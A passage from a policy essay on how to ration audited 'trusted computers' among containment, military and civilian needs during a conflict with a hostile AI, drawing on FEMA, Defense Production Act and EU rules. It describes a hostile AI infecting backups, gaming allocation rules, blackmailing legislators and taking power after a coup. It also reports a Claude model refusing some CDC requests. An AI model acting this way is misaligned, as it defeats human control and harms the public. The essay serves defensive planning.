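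Requiring two signatures gives better protection against such rare betrayals. Suppose that ten of the 200 auditors are working for the AI, knowingly or not. If one auditor checks each machine, the chance of getting one of the ten is 1 in 20. If the authority pairs auditors at random for each machine, the chance that both are among the ten is about 1 in 440. The pairing has to be unpredictable, and the two auditors should use separate tools, because a single corrupted tool could give both the same false result. Since a second signature halves the number of machines certified each day, the authority might require it only where the effects of a false certificate could spread furthest, beginning with the auditors' own computers.

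## What present law and continuity plans put first

The United States has rules for which government functions to keep running in a disaster, whose communication lines to repair first, and whose orders a supplier must fill first. Nobody wrote them for trusted computers, but officials would probably use them in an emergency because agencies, network carriers and manufacturers already follow them. A military command center, a hospital and a water utility that wanted the same machines would fare differently under each set of rules.

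### The eight National Essential Functions

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) writes the continuity directives that federal agencies follow. These directives start from eight National Essential Functions, which the federal government intends to keep performing through any catastrophe. The short names in the table below come from FEMA's *National Continuity Programs* (2020), and the last column matches each function to the claims on trusted computing it would mostly support.

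| | National Essential Function | Claim on trusted computing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preserve our constitutional government | None directly |
| 2 | Provide visible leadership | None directly |
| 3 | Defend the country | Defense and containment |
| 4 | Maintain foreign relations | Defense and containment, through talks with rivals |
| 5 | Protect the homeland | Containment |
| 6 | Provide emergency response and recovery | Civilian survival |
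| 7 | Maintain a stable economy | Civilian survival, where food depends on payments |
| 8 | Provide critical government services | Civilian survival |

This order would produce odd results if it were a ranking. The first function covers all three branches of government, so a federal court's filing system would get a trusted computer before an army headquarters. Defense would come well before emergency response, and federal health and safety services would come last.

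The way agencies use the list suggests that its numbers are only labels. FEMA's *Federal Executive Branch Essential Functions Risk Identification and Management* (2024) sets out how an agency derives its own essential functions.

1. The agency lists its functions, the law that requires each one, and what each one produces.
2. It picks out its Mission Essential Functions, which serve its core mission and cannot wait until an emergency is over. It gives each one a maximum tolerable downtime, the longest interruption before the mission suffers unacceptable damage.
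3. Its leaders approve the list.
4. It works out what staff, equipment, data and sites each function needs, and how each might fail.
5. If a function must run continuously to support one of the eight national functions, the agency proposes it as a Primary Mission Essential Function. An interagency board reviews the proposal, and an official called the National Continuity Coordinator makes the final decision.

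An agency that proposes a function must name the national function it most directly supports, but these steps don't favor a function that supports number 3 over one that supports number 8. Most agency functions support none of the eight. A 2020 White House order also required agencies to be able to perform all eight continuously, "regardless of threat or condition", so planners have no need to rank them.

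There is good reason to list constitutional government first, because nobody could lawfully direct the other seven functions if it had collapsed. But that reason doesn't explain why foreign relations come before emergency response, so it doesn't show that the whole list is in order of importance.

### Recovery times that assume clean equipment

An agency must be able to perform all its essential functions within 12 hours of activating its continuity plan. It must then keep them going for at least 30 days or until normal operations resume. It can move its staff to another site, hand the work to a different office, spread the work across several sites in advance, or protect the equipment it has.

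These methods work well against a fire or a flood, which damages only one building. A hostile AI might already be in the computers at the alternate site. Among FEMA's examples of precautions, the AI could infect backup servers and virtual storage but not paper copies.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 federal agencies each need 20 trusted computers to meet the 12-hour limit. In the earlier example, 200 auditors cleared 500 computers in a ten-hour day, which is enough for 25 agencies. The other 75 would miss the deadline, the last of them by almost three days. The list of national functions does not help decide which 25 agencies should go first.

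The maximum tolerable downtimes would be more useful. Suppose that auditors can equip one facility a day, and that a command center can last one day without trusted computers, a hospital two days, and a water utility with a full tank three days. If auditors equip them in that order, all three keep running. If they equip the water utility first, the command center can't do the work that depends on its computers for at least a day.

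This method works only when the auditors can reach everyone in time. If the hospital, like the command center, could last only one day, one of them would fail, and their downtimes would not show which failure would kill more people. FEMA defines the downtime limit by damage to an agency's mission, and an agency that wants to be served early has a reason to report a short limit.

The directives cover federal agencies, so they don't directly cover a city's waterworks. Even the eighth national function, which concerns health, safety and welfare, covers only federal services. A utility that supplies a federal agency counts as an "external dependency", and the agency must consider how well the utility would withstand an emergency. A waterworks that supplies a military base would therefore appear in the base's plans, but one in a town with no federal offices might not appear in any federal agency's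 plans.

### A review with no visible result

The current series of directives began in December 2023 with FEMA's *Continuity Planning Framework for the Federal Executive Branch* (2023). The directive on essential functions and FEMA's *Federal Executive Branch Continuity Program Management Requirements* (2024) followed in August 2024.

In a March order, the White House (2025) complained that the government organized preparedness through "overlapping and overbroad" functions. It named the National Essential Functions and five other lists and gave the Secretary of Homeland Security a year to propose changes.

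That year ended in March 2026, and at least one department still works from the old lists. The Department of Energy's *Continuity Programs* (2026), an internal order dated August 5, bases its requirements on the three FEMA directives and a 2016 national continuity policy, and describes them all as "currently in circulation". This is good evidence that no replacement for the functions had reached the department by then. It is weaker evidence about which national policy is in force, because the order cites the 2016 policy rather than the one President Biden signed on January 19, 2025. Parts of continuity policy are secret, so the review may have had results the public cannot see.

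The March 2025 order also began a shift from planning for all hazards to planning for particular risks, as a law firm explains in *Trump EO on Preparedness and Resilience Could Signal Major Shifts*. Officials are to keep a National Risk Register, revise it at least every four years, and use it to guide federal budgets. Under FEMA's directive, by contrast, the best way for agencies to manage emerging threats is to fix weaknesses that any threat could exploit. Under the newer approach, agencies might prepare for a hostile AI only if officials had already judged it serious enough to put on the register.

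### How the telephone system ranks its users

Telecommunications Service Priority is much closer to a true ranking. The Federal Communications Commission created it in 1988 so that carriers would repair the most important telephone and data lines first, and CISA now manages it. Each enrolled line has a restoration level from 1 to 5. After an outage, carriers repair enrolled lines in order, starting with level 1, and serve ordinary customers last. If a carrier has no spare capacity, it can disconnect a lower-ranked user to restore a higher-ranked one.

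The commission's rules have two categories. "Emergency" covers new lines needed so urgently that the carrier must install them as soon as possible, whatever the cost. "Essential" covers other important lines and has four subcategories, each with a maximum priority level that its lines can normally receive.

| Subcategory | Examples | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| National security leadership | The president's communications, military command critical to national survival, carriers' own repair lines | 1 |
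| National security posture and attack warning | Command of military forces, intelligence, diplomacy | 2 |
| Public health, safety, and law and order | Hospitals, police, public utilities, air traffic control | 3 |
| Public welfare and the national economy | Food distribution, the financial system | 4 |

In general, then, the armed forces come before hospitals, and hospitals come before food, which ranks no higher than banking.

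Carriers' repair lines have level 1 priority because every other repair depends on them. By the same reasoning, auditors' own computers would rank first among trusted machines. Other containment work has no subcategory of its own. Military staff searching their networks for the AI might qualify for level 2, but an AI company studying a captured copy could have no priority unless a federal agency sponsored it.

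A civilian hospital or utility outside the federal government also needs a federal sponsor, and it must enroll a line before the line fails. A water company that never applied is treated like any other customer, however many people it serves.

Suppose a broken cable cuts five lines at a command center, which have priority level 2, and three at a hospital and two at a water utility, which all have level 3. The carrier can repair two lines an hour, so it finishes the command center's lines after two and a half hours and the rest after five. Because the hospital and the utility have the same level, the carrier has to choose between them some other way.

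Each level applies to a single line, not a whole organization, and users are supposed to enroll only the lines they need. If only two of the command center's lines carried orders to troops and the other three handled payroll, the hospital and the utility would both have full service after three and a half hours.

A strict ranking does limited harm here because carriers keep working until everyone has service again, but it would do more harm with a fixed stock of computers. If an authority had 40 trusted machines and the command center requested 30, the hospital and the utility would share ten, and if it requested all 40, they would get none. The requirement to enroll only the minimum is the closest thing to a cap, and it works only if someone outside the command center checks what the minimum is.

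### DO and DX orders under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to fill some orders before others. Under the Commerce Department's rules, each of these orders is rated either DO or DX. A supplier must fill DX orders before DO orders, and both before unrated ones. Orders with the same rating rank equally, so if two accepted ones conflict, the supplier first fills the one with the earlier required delivery date.

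The Defense Department reserves the DX rating for a short list of its most urgent programs, and the secretary or deputy secretary must approve each one. This guards against the overuse of top ratings that ruined the wartime system.

A civilian order can also get a DO rating, because the Act defines national defense broadly. The definition includes military and energy production, homeland security, emergency preparedness under the main disaster relief law, and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". So repairing a city's water system after an attack can count as national defense. However, the city cannot rate its own order and needs authorization from a federal agency.

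Presidents have used the breadth of the Defense Production Act freely. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) notes that both the first Trump administration and the Biden administration used the Act during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the government gave priority to vaccine contracts. In 2026 President Trump applied it to glyphosate-based weedkillers in an order available from Ballotpedia, *Promoting the National Defense by Ensuring an Adequate Supply of Elemental Phosphorus* (2026).

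In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, objects to this "ever-expanding definition of national defense". He thinks the Act has become a way for presidents of both parties to subsidize favored industries. The broad definition helps a hospital that needs trusted computers, because it makes the hospital eligible for priority. But it also covers missiles, weedkiller and waterworks without ranking them, so the choice between them depends on who assigns the ratings.

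Suppose a company has accepted orders for 50 audited computers. A hospital wants ten by Wednesday, a water utility ten by Thursday, and a command center 30 by Friday. Auditors then find that ten of the computers are infected, which leaves 40.

| Ratings | Hospital | Water utility | Command center |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three orders DO | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Command center DX, the others DO | 10 | 0 | 30 |
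| Hospital and command center DO, utility unrated | 10 | 0 | 30 |

When all three orders have the same rating, delivery dates determine which is filled first, so every buyer has a reason to ask for an earlier date than it needs. When the utility has no rating, it gets nothing, even though it wanted its computers before the command center did. None of these results depends on how many people would die if an order went unfilled.

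### What the Act cannot do

Two exceptions to the priority power would be important for trusted computing. First, the power doesn't cover employment contracts, so the government could move a hospital's order to the front of an auditing firm's queue but could not use this power to make an individual auditor take a job. Second, a company may refuse a rated order for something it keeps only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years, so a bank with 500 clean computers in a vault could probably refuse to sell them.

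The Act also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. Commerce's rules allow for allotments like those of the Controlled Materials Plan, so an authority could cap the command center's share of trusted machines and reserve some for water systems and hospitals, though the law does not require this.

The president may control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause "appreciable hardship". The Congressional Research Service describes this test as a condition on the priority and allocation powers generally, but the statute applies it to control of the market.

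The test would not restrain a president much in this emergency. The order on weedkillers contained the required findings in a single sentence, and trusted computers would be far scarcer than weedkillers. The test also doesn't guarantee civilians a minimum. It covers whether defense needs justify interfering with the market, and once the president has made the findings, the Act lets the government decide how to divide the computers.

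### The Act's status in December 2026

The Defense Production Act is in force in early December 2026 under a short extension. Congress had already moved the expiry date of most of its powers from January 30 to September 30, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) explains. A temporary funding law then extended them for as long as that law lasts, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027*. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the president signed the funding law in early September and that it runs until December 11.

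The president has since invoked the Act, on October 22, to offer financial help for oil production, refining and pipelines, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. But in mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described both the defense budget and the annual defense bill as unsettled. Unless Congress extends it again, the power to issue new ratings will lapse when the funding law ends.

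One of the few provisions that never expire lets competing companies make voluntary agreements with the government for national defense, with some protection from antitrust law. AI companies, cloud operators and network carriers might need such agreements to coordinate containment. The Federal Register's *Presidential Determination and Delegation of Authority Under Section 708* (2026) records that on June 11 the president delegated authority over these agreements to the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense.

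A pending bill, which a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April, would extend the Act to September 2031. It would let the president use the priority power only for a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A president fighting a hostile AI would surely have declared an emergency, so the new condition would have little effect during the conflict. It could matter more before a conflict, if officials wanted to use ratings to build up a reserve of sealed computers.

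### Who can issue ratings

The president has delegated most of these powers through a 2012 executive order. *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026), by the law firm Covington, calls the order the government's operating manual for the Act. The order gave authority over health resources to the Department of Health and Human Services, over water resources to the Defense Department, and over everything not assigned to another department, which would include computers, to Commerce. The Defense Department decides which military programs qualify for priority, and Homeland Security decides for most civilian emergencies.

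The president changed these delegations several times in 2026. An order of March 13, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026), amended the 2012 order. In July he delegated authority over recoverable critical minerals, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Delegates Defense Production Act Authority* (2026). The White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026) amended the 2012 order again in September.

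The September order lets the secretaries of Energy and the Interior each use the Defense Production Act for the kinds of energy their own departments are responsible for, according to a local news report, *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026). Previously, Energy had authority over all kinds of energy. The order also lets the secretaries of the Interior, Commerce and Energy each use powers from the Act's section on priorities and allocations. Energy disputes between Interior and Energy go first to the National Energy Dominance Council, and those that affect military operations or defense infrastructure must also go to the National Security Council.

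These changes mostly concern energy and minerals, so Commerce probably still has authority over orders for computers. But three departments might have separate powers over a power company's request for trusted controls. If a military base wanted the same controls, the dispute could go to the National Security Council.

### When the NSA had a model and CISA did not

In the spring of 2026, access to a scarce security tool was divided without any formal ranking. The AI company Anthropic gave about 40 organizations access to its Mythos Preview model instead of releasing it publicly, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Many of those organizations used it to look for weaknesses in their own networks.

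The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's Mythos model even though the department was in a dispute with the company, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* reported that CISA, which helps protect power plants, water utilities and banks, had no access. Each article relied on two unnamed sources, and neither agency confirmed the account.

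Nobody has shown that Anthropic or the government deliberately put military needs first. Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model's capabilities, and the Commerce Department was reportedly testing it, so the company had not shut out civilian agencies. When access is arranged informally, a weakened agency can get it later than others even if nobody has decided that its work matters less. CISA had lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025, which may have slowed its efforts to secure access, though Axios could not establish whether this was the reason.

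The White House's national cyber director was among the officials negotiating wider access for civilian agencies. Axios' later article *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* says that CISA "did not receive initial access", which leaves open whether it got the model afterwards. A draft executive order would have given CISA a role in coordinating repairs to security flaws, alongside the NSA, the Treasury and the White House, but the administration postponed the signing.

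Access to Mythos is a limited comparison for access to trusted computers. Anthropic restricted Mythos because it considered the model dangerous, and giving CISA access would not have taken the model away from the NSA, while a trusted computer at a command center cannot also be at a water utility. Anthropic is also a private company, and it chose who got the model without any legal duty to rank recipients. Access to a model that finds software flaws does not make the computer running it trustworthy.

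In Britain, by contrast, the NSA's counterparts said they had access to the model through the AI Security Institute, a government body. If one public body distributes a scarce tool, its officials at least have to consider each agency that goes without.

### A separate civilian pool in the European Union

The EU's Cyber Solidarity Act, which took effect in February 2025, created the EU Cybersecurity Reserve for civilian emergencies. The Reserve consists of private security companies contracted to help after a large cyberattack. National cyber authorities can request this help for hospitals, water suppliers, power companies and other critical organizations. In August 2025 the European Commission gave ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, €36 million to run the Reserve for three years, or about €440,000 a year for each of the 27 member states.

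Under the European criteria, officials who receive several requests at once consider how severe each incident is, how important the affected organization is, what harm could follow, whether the incident could spread to other countries, and what the country asking for help has already done. These criteria give more weight to the incident itself than the American telephone rules, which are based mostly on the type of user, so a hospital that had lost everything could go ahead of a water utility with a minor intrusion. Considering spread would also suit a conflict with a hostile AI, because an infected network carrier could endanger far more people than an infected clinic.

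The command center would normally not be in the queue for the Reserve's help, because EU law leaves national security to the member states and the Reserve mainly protects civilian organizations. Hospitals and waterworks therefore do not have to compete with an army for that help, whereas they would under the American priority systems.

But the Reserve's experts are employees of private companies, and an army could hire the same companies or call up the same people. Civilians' protection would depend on whether the companies' contracts with the Reserve took precedence. The Reserve also works best when a few countries need help and the rest can spare it. If a hostile AI struck all 27 countries at once, each would want the same few experts, and most would have to rely on the auditors they had at home.

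## Who may decide, and what makes the decision legitimate

A division of trusted computers can be right but unlawful, or lawful but give the people who lose no reason to accept it. In the earlier example with 100 machines, expected deaths were lowest when 76 went to containment and 24 to civilian survival. A colonel who seized the machines at gunpoint and split them that way would be dividing them correctly but without authority. A legislature would have that authority even if it wrongly voted to give all 100 to containment. If a lawful official chose 76 and 24 without explaining why, residents of a town whose water pumps still didn't work could not tell his decision from favoritism.

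Better estimates can improve how trusted computing is divided, and law can authorize the decision, but neither gives the town a reason to accept it. That matters for containment too, which needs the public's cooperation.

### Soldiers as judges of their own claim

The case for military control rests on speed, secrecy and unity of command, the principle that one commander is responsible for each objective. Armed forces staff watch centers day and night, have couriers and guards, and are used to hiding the location of valuable equipment from an enemy. A single commander would not promise the same machine to both a radar station and a waterworks. These advantages matter most just after a capable AI escapes, when waiting a day for a committee would do the most harm.

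But civilians can also keep secrets, act quickly and reach a single decision. Civilian intelligence agencies keep secrets, and officials with a prepared list can act as fast as officers. The War Production Board got single decisions from a committee of rival agencies by giving its civilian chairman the final say. The armed forces' real advantage is that they already have staff and couriers, whereas a new civilian office would have to recruit them. That is at least as good a reason to lend military staff to a civilian decision-maker as to put a general in charge.

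The main objection to military control is that the armed forces would be judging their own claim. Even unselfish officers could judge it badly, because a general has learned over a career what happens when a headquarters loses communications but has probably never learned what happens in a dialysis ward when its machines stop.

Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957) defends what he called objective civilian control, in which civilians give a professional officer corps wide freedom in military matters and the officers stay out of politics in return. Applied to trusted computers, this would let generals decide which headquarters gets a machine, but not whether a headquarters should come before a hospital. A general's training equips him to say that missile warning will fail with fewer than 30 machines, but gives him no special insight into whether missile warning matters more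 than a city's water. The US government divided the work in roughly this way in 1942, when civilians set the total for munitions and asked the Joint Chiefs to choose the cuts.

Civilians still have to decide whether to believe the general's figure. Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) treats civilians as an employer and the military as an employee who knows more about the job. Civilians can't easily tell whether 30 machines is the true minimum or a generous estimate, so they have to order inspections, hear rival experts, and punish officers who mislead them. A civilian overseer with no trusted computer would have to read the general's reports on a machine that the AI might control, or on one lent by the general. The overseer therefore needs a few trusted machines and some independent auditors, even though those machines won't help supply water or find copies of the AI.

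Feaver also holds that civilians in a democracy have a right to be wrong. An elected government may overrule good military advice because it answers to the public for the result. This is easiest to accept when voters can punish a mistake at the next election, but there might be no next election if the mistake let a hostile AI take permanent control. A defender of military control could say that the right to be wrong does not cover mistakes of that kind. But no officer has fought such an AI, so generals could make the same mistake, and fewer people would be in a position to stop them. Eliot Cohen's *Supreme Command* (2002) argues that leaders such as Lincoln and Churchill succeeded partly because they kept questioning their commanders.

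A civilian can have a conflict of interest too. An energy secretary would be biased toward the power grid over hospitals, and a health secretary would have the opposite bias. Someone with no department to supply should decide, such as the chairman of a separate board.

### The steel seizure of 1952

Even a president needs legal authority to take computers from their owners. In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman feared a shortage of weapons and ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 against Truman. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that neither a statute nor the president's position as commander in chief authorized the seizure. He said that seizing property to keep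 production going was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities."

Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which ranks a president's power by what Congress has done. The power is strongest when Congress has authorized the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will. Jackson placed the seizure in the weakest group because Congress had provided other ways to deal with such disputes and had declined in 1947 to add a general power of seizure. Chief Justice Fred Vinson argued in dissent that Truman had only kept steel flowing to a country at war until Congress could act, and had reported to Congress at once.

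Suppose a president wanted the 500 clean computers in the bank's vault from the earlier example. A rated order under the Defense Production Act would probably not reach them, and Congress let the Act's separate power to requisition property lapse in 1953. Other laws let the government take over a factory that refuses certain military orders in wartime, but a bank isn't a factory. Under Jackson's test, taking the computers might fall in the uncertain group, or in the weakest one if judges read the lapse as Congress refusing the president that power.

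The Supreme Court decided the steel case within eight weeks of the seizure. That was very fast for a court, but eight weeks is a long time for a city to be without water. Congress could avoid the delay by passing a short law beforehand that let the president requisition idle trusted machines for a fixed period and required him to pay their owners.

### Fair rationing when the enemy can read

Norman Daniels and James Sabin studied how American insurers and health systems refuse to pay for treatments that patients want. In *Setting Limits Fairly* (2002), they start from the fact that reasonable people disagree about how to ration care and share no principle that settles most cases. They argue that people who lose can still accept a decision as legitimate if the process meets four conditions.

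1. The decision and the reasons for it are public.
2. The reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting needs with limited means.
3. People can challenge a decision, and the decider can revise it in the light of new evidence.
4. Someone enforces the other conditions.

Publicity would be the hardest condition to meet. If the authority published a list of the waterworks with trusted controllers, the AI would know which plants to sabotage and which it could take over easily. Publishing only the rules is safer, but the AI could exploit those too. If the authority promised ten machines to any city that had gone three days without water, the AI could cut off water to ten cities and draw 100 machines away from the search for its own copies. The authority could instead publish the kinds of reason that count, such as lives at risk and whether a service can be run by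 hand, and keep the exact thresholds secret. It could also cap the number of machines it allocates to any one kind of emergency.

Officials can still meet the requirement for relevant reasons in secret, since a reason does not have to be published to be relevant. But secrecy makes it easier for an official who favors his home state to write down a respectable reason and never have to defend it. Even an honest official gets limited help from this condition, because stopping the AI and supplying water are both relevant, and Daniels and Sabin offer no formula for weighing one against the other. Their conditions are meant for judging whether to accept a decision, so someone else has to work out what the decision should be.

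Appeals can survive in a reduced form, in which a water company disputes what the authority believes about it without learning what anyone else received. British courts face a similar problem in national security cases and use special advocates, lawyers cleared to see secret evidence and argue against it for someone who cannot. Once advocates have seen the evidence, they normally need permission to discuss the case with that person. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that terrorism suspects under control orders must be told enough about the allegations to answer them. The authority could likewise tell a water company that it received no trusted computing because its staff could run all 12 stations by hand. The company could then reply that half its staff were ill.

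A successful appeal is useless, though, if the authority has no machine left to award. In the 100-machine example, where defeat would kill 300 million people, keeping five machines idle for appeals would add about 700,000 expected deaths. It would be better to use those five for jobs that can stop at short notice, and reassign them when an appeal succeeds.

### Ways to review a secret allocation

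Legislators could debate and publish a rule for allocating trusted computing before any emergency, when no town knows whether it will lose out. People who had a chance to contest the rule have a better reason to accept its results than people who first hear of it when their water is cut off. But nobody can foresee which services will fail, and the rule may well be in a future AI's training data, since companies train AI models on public text. Both problems are smaller if the rule fixes shares for only the first two weeks and then lets an authority change them at its discretion.

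A small group of legislators could meet in secret to review how trusted computers are allocated. American law already lets the president limit notice of the most sensitive covert operations to eight congressional leaders. In 2003, after a similarly restricted briefing about a surveillance program, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Cheney that he could not properly evaluate the program, much less endorse it, because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff. For their review to give the public much assurance, legislators would need technical staff in the room and the power to suspend a decision.

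Officials could also promise to publish everything later, and make that promise harder to evade. Each day they would write down the allocation and the reasons for it, add a long random number, compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole text on a trusted machine, and publish only the fingerprint. The random number stops the AI from guessing likely allocations and testing each guess against the fingerprint. When officials release the text, anyone can recompute the fingerprint to check whether the text has changed. Sealed paper copies held by a judge and an opposition leader would work nearly as well.

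Neither method proves that the recorded reasons were the real ones, and publication after ten years comes too late to help a town without water. If allotments expire after a few weeks and the machines are then moved, officials could publish the old list fairly soon, because the AI would learn much less from it.

### Emergency powers that expire

Officials who receive power to divide a country's computers may be slow to give it up. Bruce Ackerman, in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), proposes that emergency powers lapse unless legislators keep renewing them by increasingly large majorities. The executive could act alone for only about a week. The table shows one version of his schedule for a chamber of 100 members.

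| Period | Votes needed to continue | Votes that can end the powers |
|---|---|---|
| First two months | 51 | 50 |
| Months 3 and 4 | 60 | 41 |
| Months 5 and 6 | 70 | 31 |
| Every two months after that | 80 | 21 |

South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which a simple majority can extend a state of emergency once and later extensions need 60 percent. Ackerman would also give opposition parties a majority of seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, and prompt access to secret documents. Those committees could do the closed review of computer allocations.

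Ackerman was thinking of terrorist attacks, which he believed could terrify a country without threatening its existence. A hostile AI might threaten a country's existence for years. From the seventh month, 21 members of a 100-member legislature could end the emergency powers while copies of the AI were still at large. An AI that wanted the powers to lapse would therefore have to deceive or blackmail only 21 members, though it would have to sway 80 to prolong a power it had learned to exploit. Either way, legislators should vote in person and on paper, because the AI could forge a remote vote.

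A failed vote would do less harm if the allocation of machines then reverted to fixed shares that legislators had agreed in advance. Legislators would then be voting on how much discretion to give officials, and a minority could limit that discretion without leaving the machines unallocated.

Robert Higgs, an economic historian, argues in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that expiry dates face strong resistance. He says the American government expanded in the great crises of the twentieth century and shrank afterwards, but stayed larger than it would have been without them. Laws stayed in force, officials and industries had reasons to keep them, and the public had come to expect the government to act. The Defense Production Act fits this account, since Congress passed it for the Korean War and still renews it.

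The War Production Board fits less well. Truman closed it within months of Japan's surrender, possibly because steel was no longer scarce. Governments also grew in peacetime, so crises probably explain only part of their growth. If computers followed the pattern of steel, the power to ration them would fade once auditors had certified enough. The power to certify them might last much longer, because people could reasonably fear infected machines for decades.

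### Deciding which computers count as trusted

If one office held every trusted computer in the country, anyone who wanted to check whether another machine was clean would have to ask that office, because the check requires a clean machine. The office could refuse to certify a rival's computers, or declare a certified batch infected and order its users to switch it off. A rival who suspected a lie would struggle to prove it, because the office would control the equipment needed to do so. Shortly before an election, the office could claim to have found infections in the computers that count votes or in those of a hostile newspaper. It could also hide a back door in every machine it certified, as Ken Thompson did with his compiler.

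*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a wider danger of this kind. In the past, people who wanted to seize a country needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI that can do their work removes this check. The paper focuses on AI systems built to be loyal to the head of an institution, systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and small groups with exclusive access to the most capable AI. A conflict with a hostile AI could easily produce exclusive access, because the only clean racks of advanced chips might run the only AI that anyone dared to use, and officials would have an honest reason to give very few people access to it.

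One objection is that trusted computing would be scarce for the plotters too. A faction with 100 clean machines could not run enough AI to replace an army, so it would still need soldiers, who might refuse orders. People could also ignore the certifying office and use uncertified computers, though a government could ban this and give a good reason. The danger is therefore smaller at the start of the conflict than in a world of abundant AI labor. It would grow during the recovery if the office came to control hundreds of thousands of machines while everyone else had none.

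Another objection is that precautions against human plotters slow down the fight against the AI, which is the greater threat. But the two dangers may not be separable. A reader who commented on *AI-enabled coups* argued that people who attempt such a coup have to trust the AI to seize power and can't easily use other humans to control it at the same time, which makes it easy for a misaligned system to take power for itself. Nobody has evidence from a real case, but the reasoning applies well to certification, because a faction that removed independent auditors from the office would remove the people most likely to notice that the AI had got in.

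Several certifying bodies would be safer than one, depending on how many signatures a machine needs.

| Rule | Can one corrupt body pass an infected machine? | Can one corrupt body block a clean machine? |
|---|---|---|
| One body certifies | Yes | Yes |
| Two bodies, both must sign | No | Yes |
| Two bodies, either may sign | Yes | No |
| Three bodies, any two must sign | No | No |

The armed forces, a civilian agency and the legislature could each run a checking body with its own machines and tools. Most machines would need checks by two of the bodies, and the third would act only when those two disagreed. Requiring a second check would at least halve the number of machines cleared each day.

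### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The American government already has legal powers to declare a supplier untrustworthy, and in 2026 it used them against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Defense Department had used a national security version of Claude since March 2025. That fall it asked Anthropic to allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

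The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a meeting on February 24 at which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and the department designated it a risk under two different statutes. The president also told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

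The disagreement was partly about who should judge safety. According to the same court's earlier *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Anthropic considered Claude unready for the two uses, while the department held that a private company should not make that decision. Anthropic thought that Claude would make grave mistakes if it controlled weapons alone, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI can do. It offered several times to help the department change suppliers. The department feared that a model might refuse to work during an operation and that people could die as a result. It cited Claude's refusal of some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred an operation overseas. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model, and the California court found no sign that the agency was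 unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem.

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled mainly for Anthropic. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it the hearing it was due before the punishment. She thought it telling that Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential to national security a few days before he declared it a threat. She accepted that the department could choose any supplier it liked.

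On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the other statute by 2 to 1. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority found the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. Since the company could enforce its restrictions by training them into Claude, the department could reasonably worry that a defense system would fail when needed. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with the California ruling because, in its reading, the other statute did not require a bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American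 company that openly built safety restrictions into its product.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority's reading could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court rehears the case and reverses the ruling, the department may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work, though the ruling doesn't bar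 Claude from the rest of the government.

The two courts also emphasized different facts. Judge Lin found that Anthropic cannot access Claude once the department has installed it, while the D.C. Circuit majority was concerned with what Anthropic might train into the model beforehand. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a model with no backdoor can still refuse an order. Certifying that a machine is free of intruders would therefore not show that its software will do what a commander asks. The government would have to test for that separately, which is easier when the maker states its restrictions openly.

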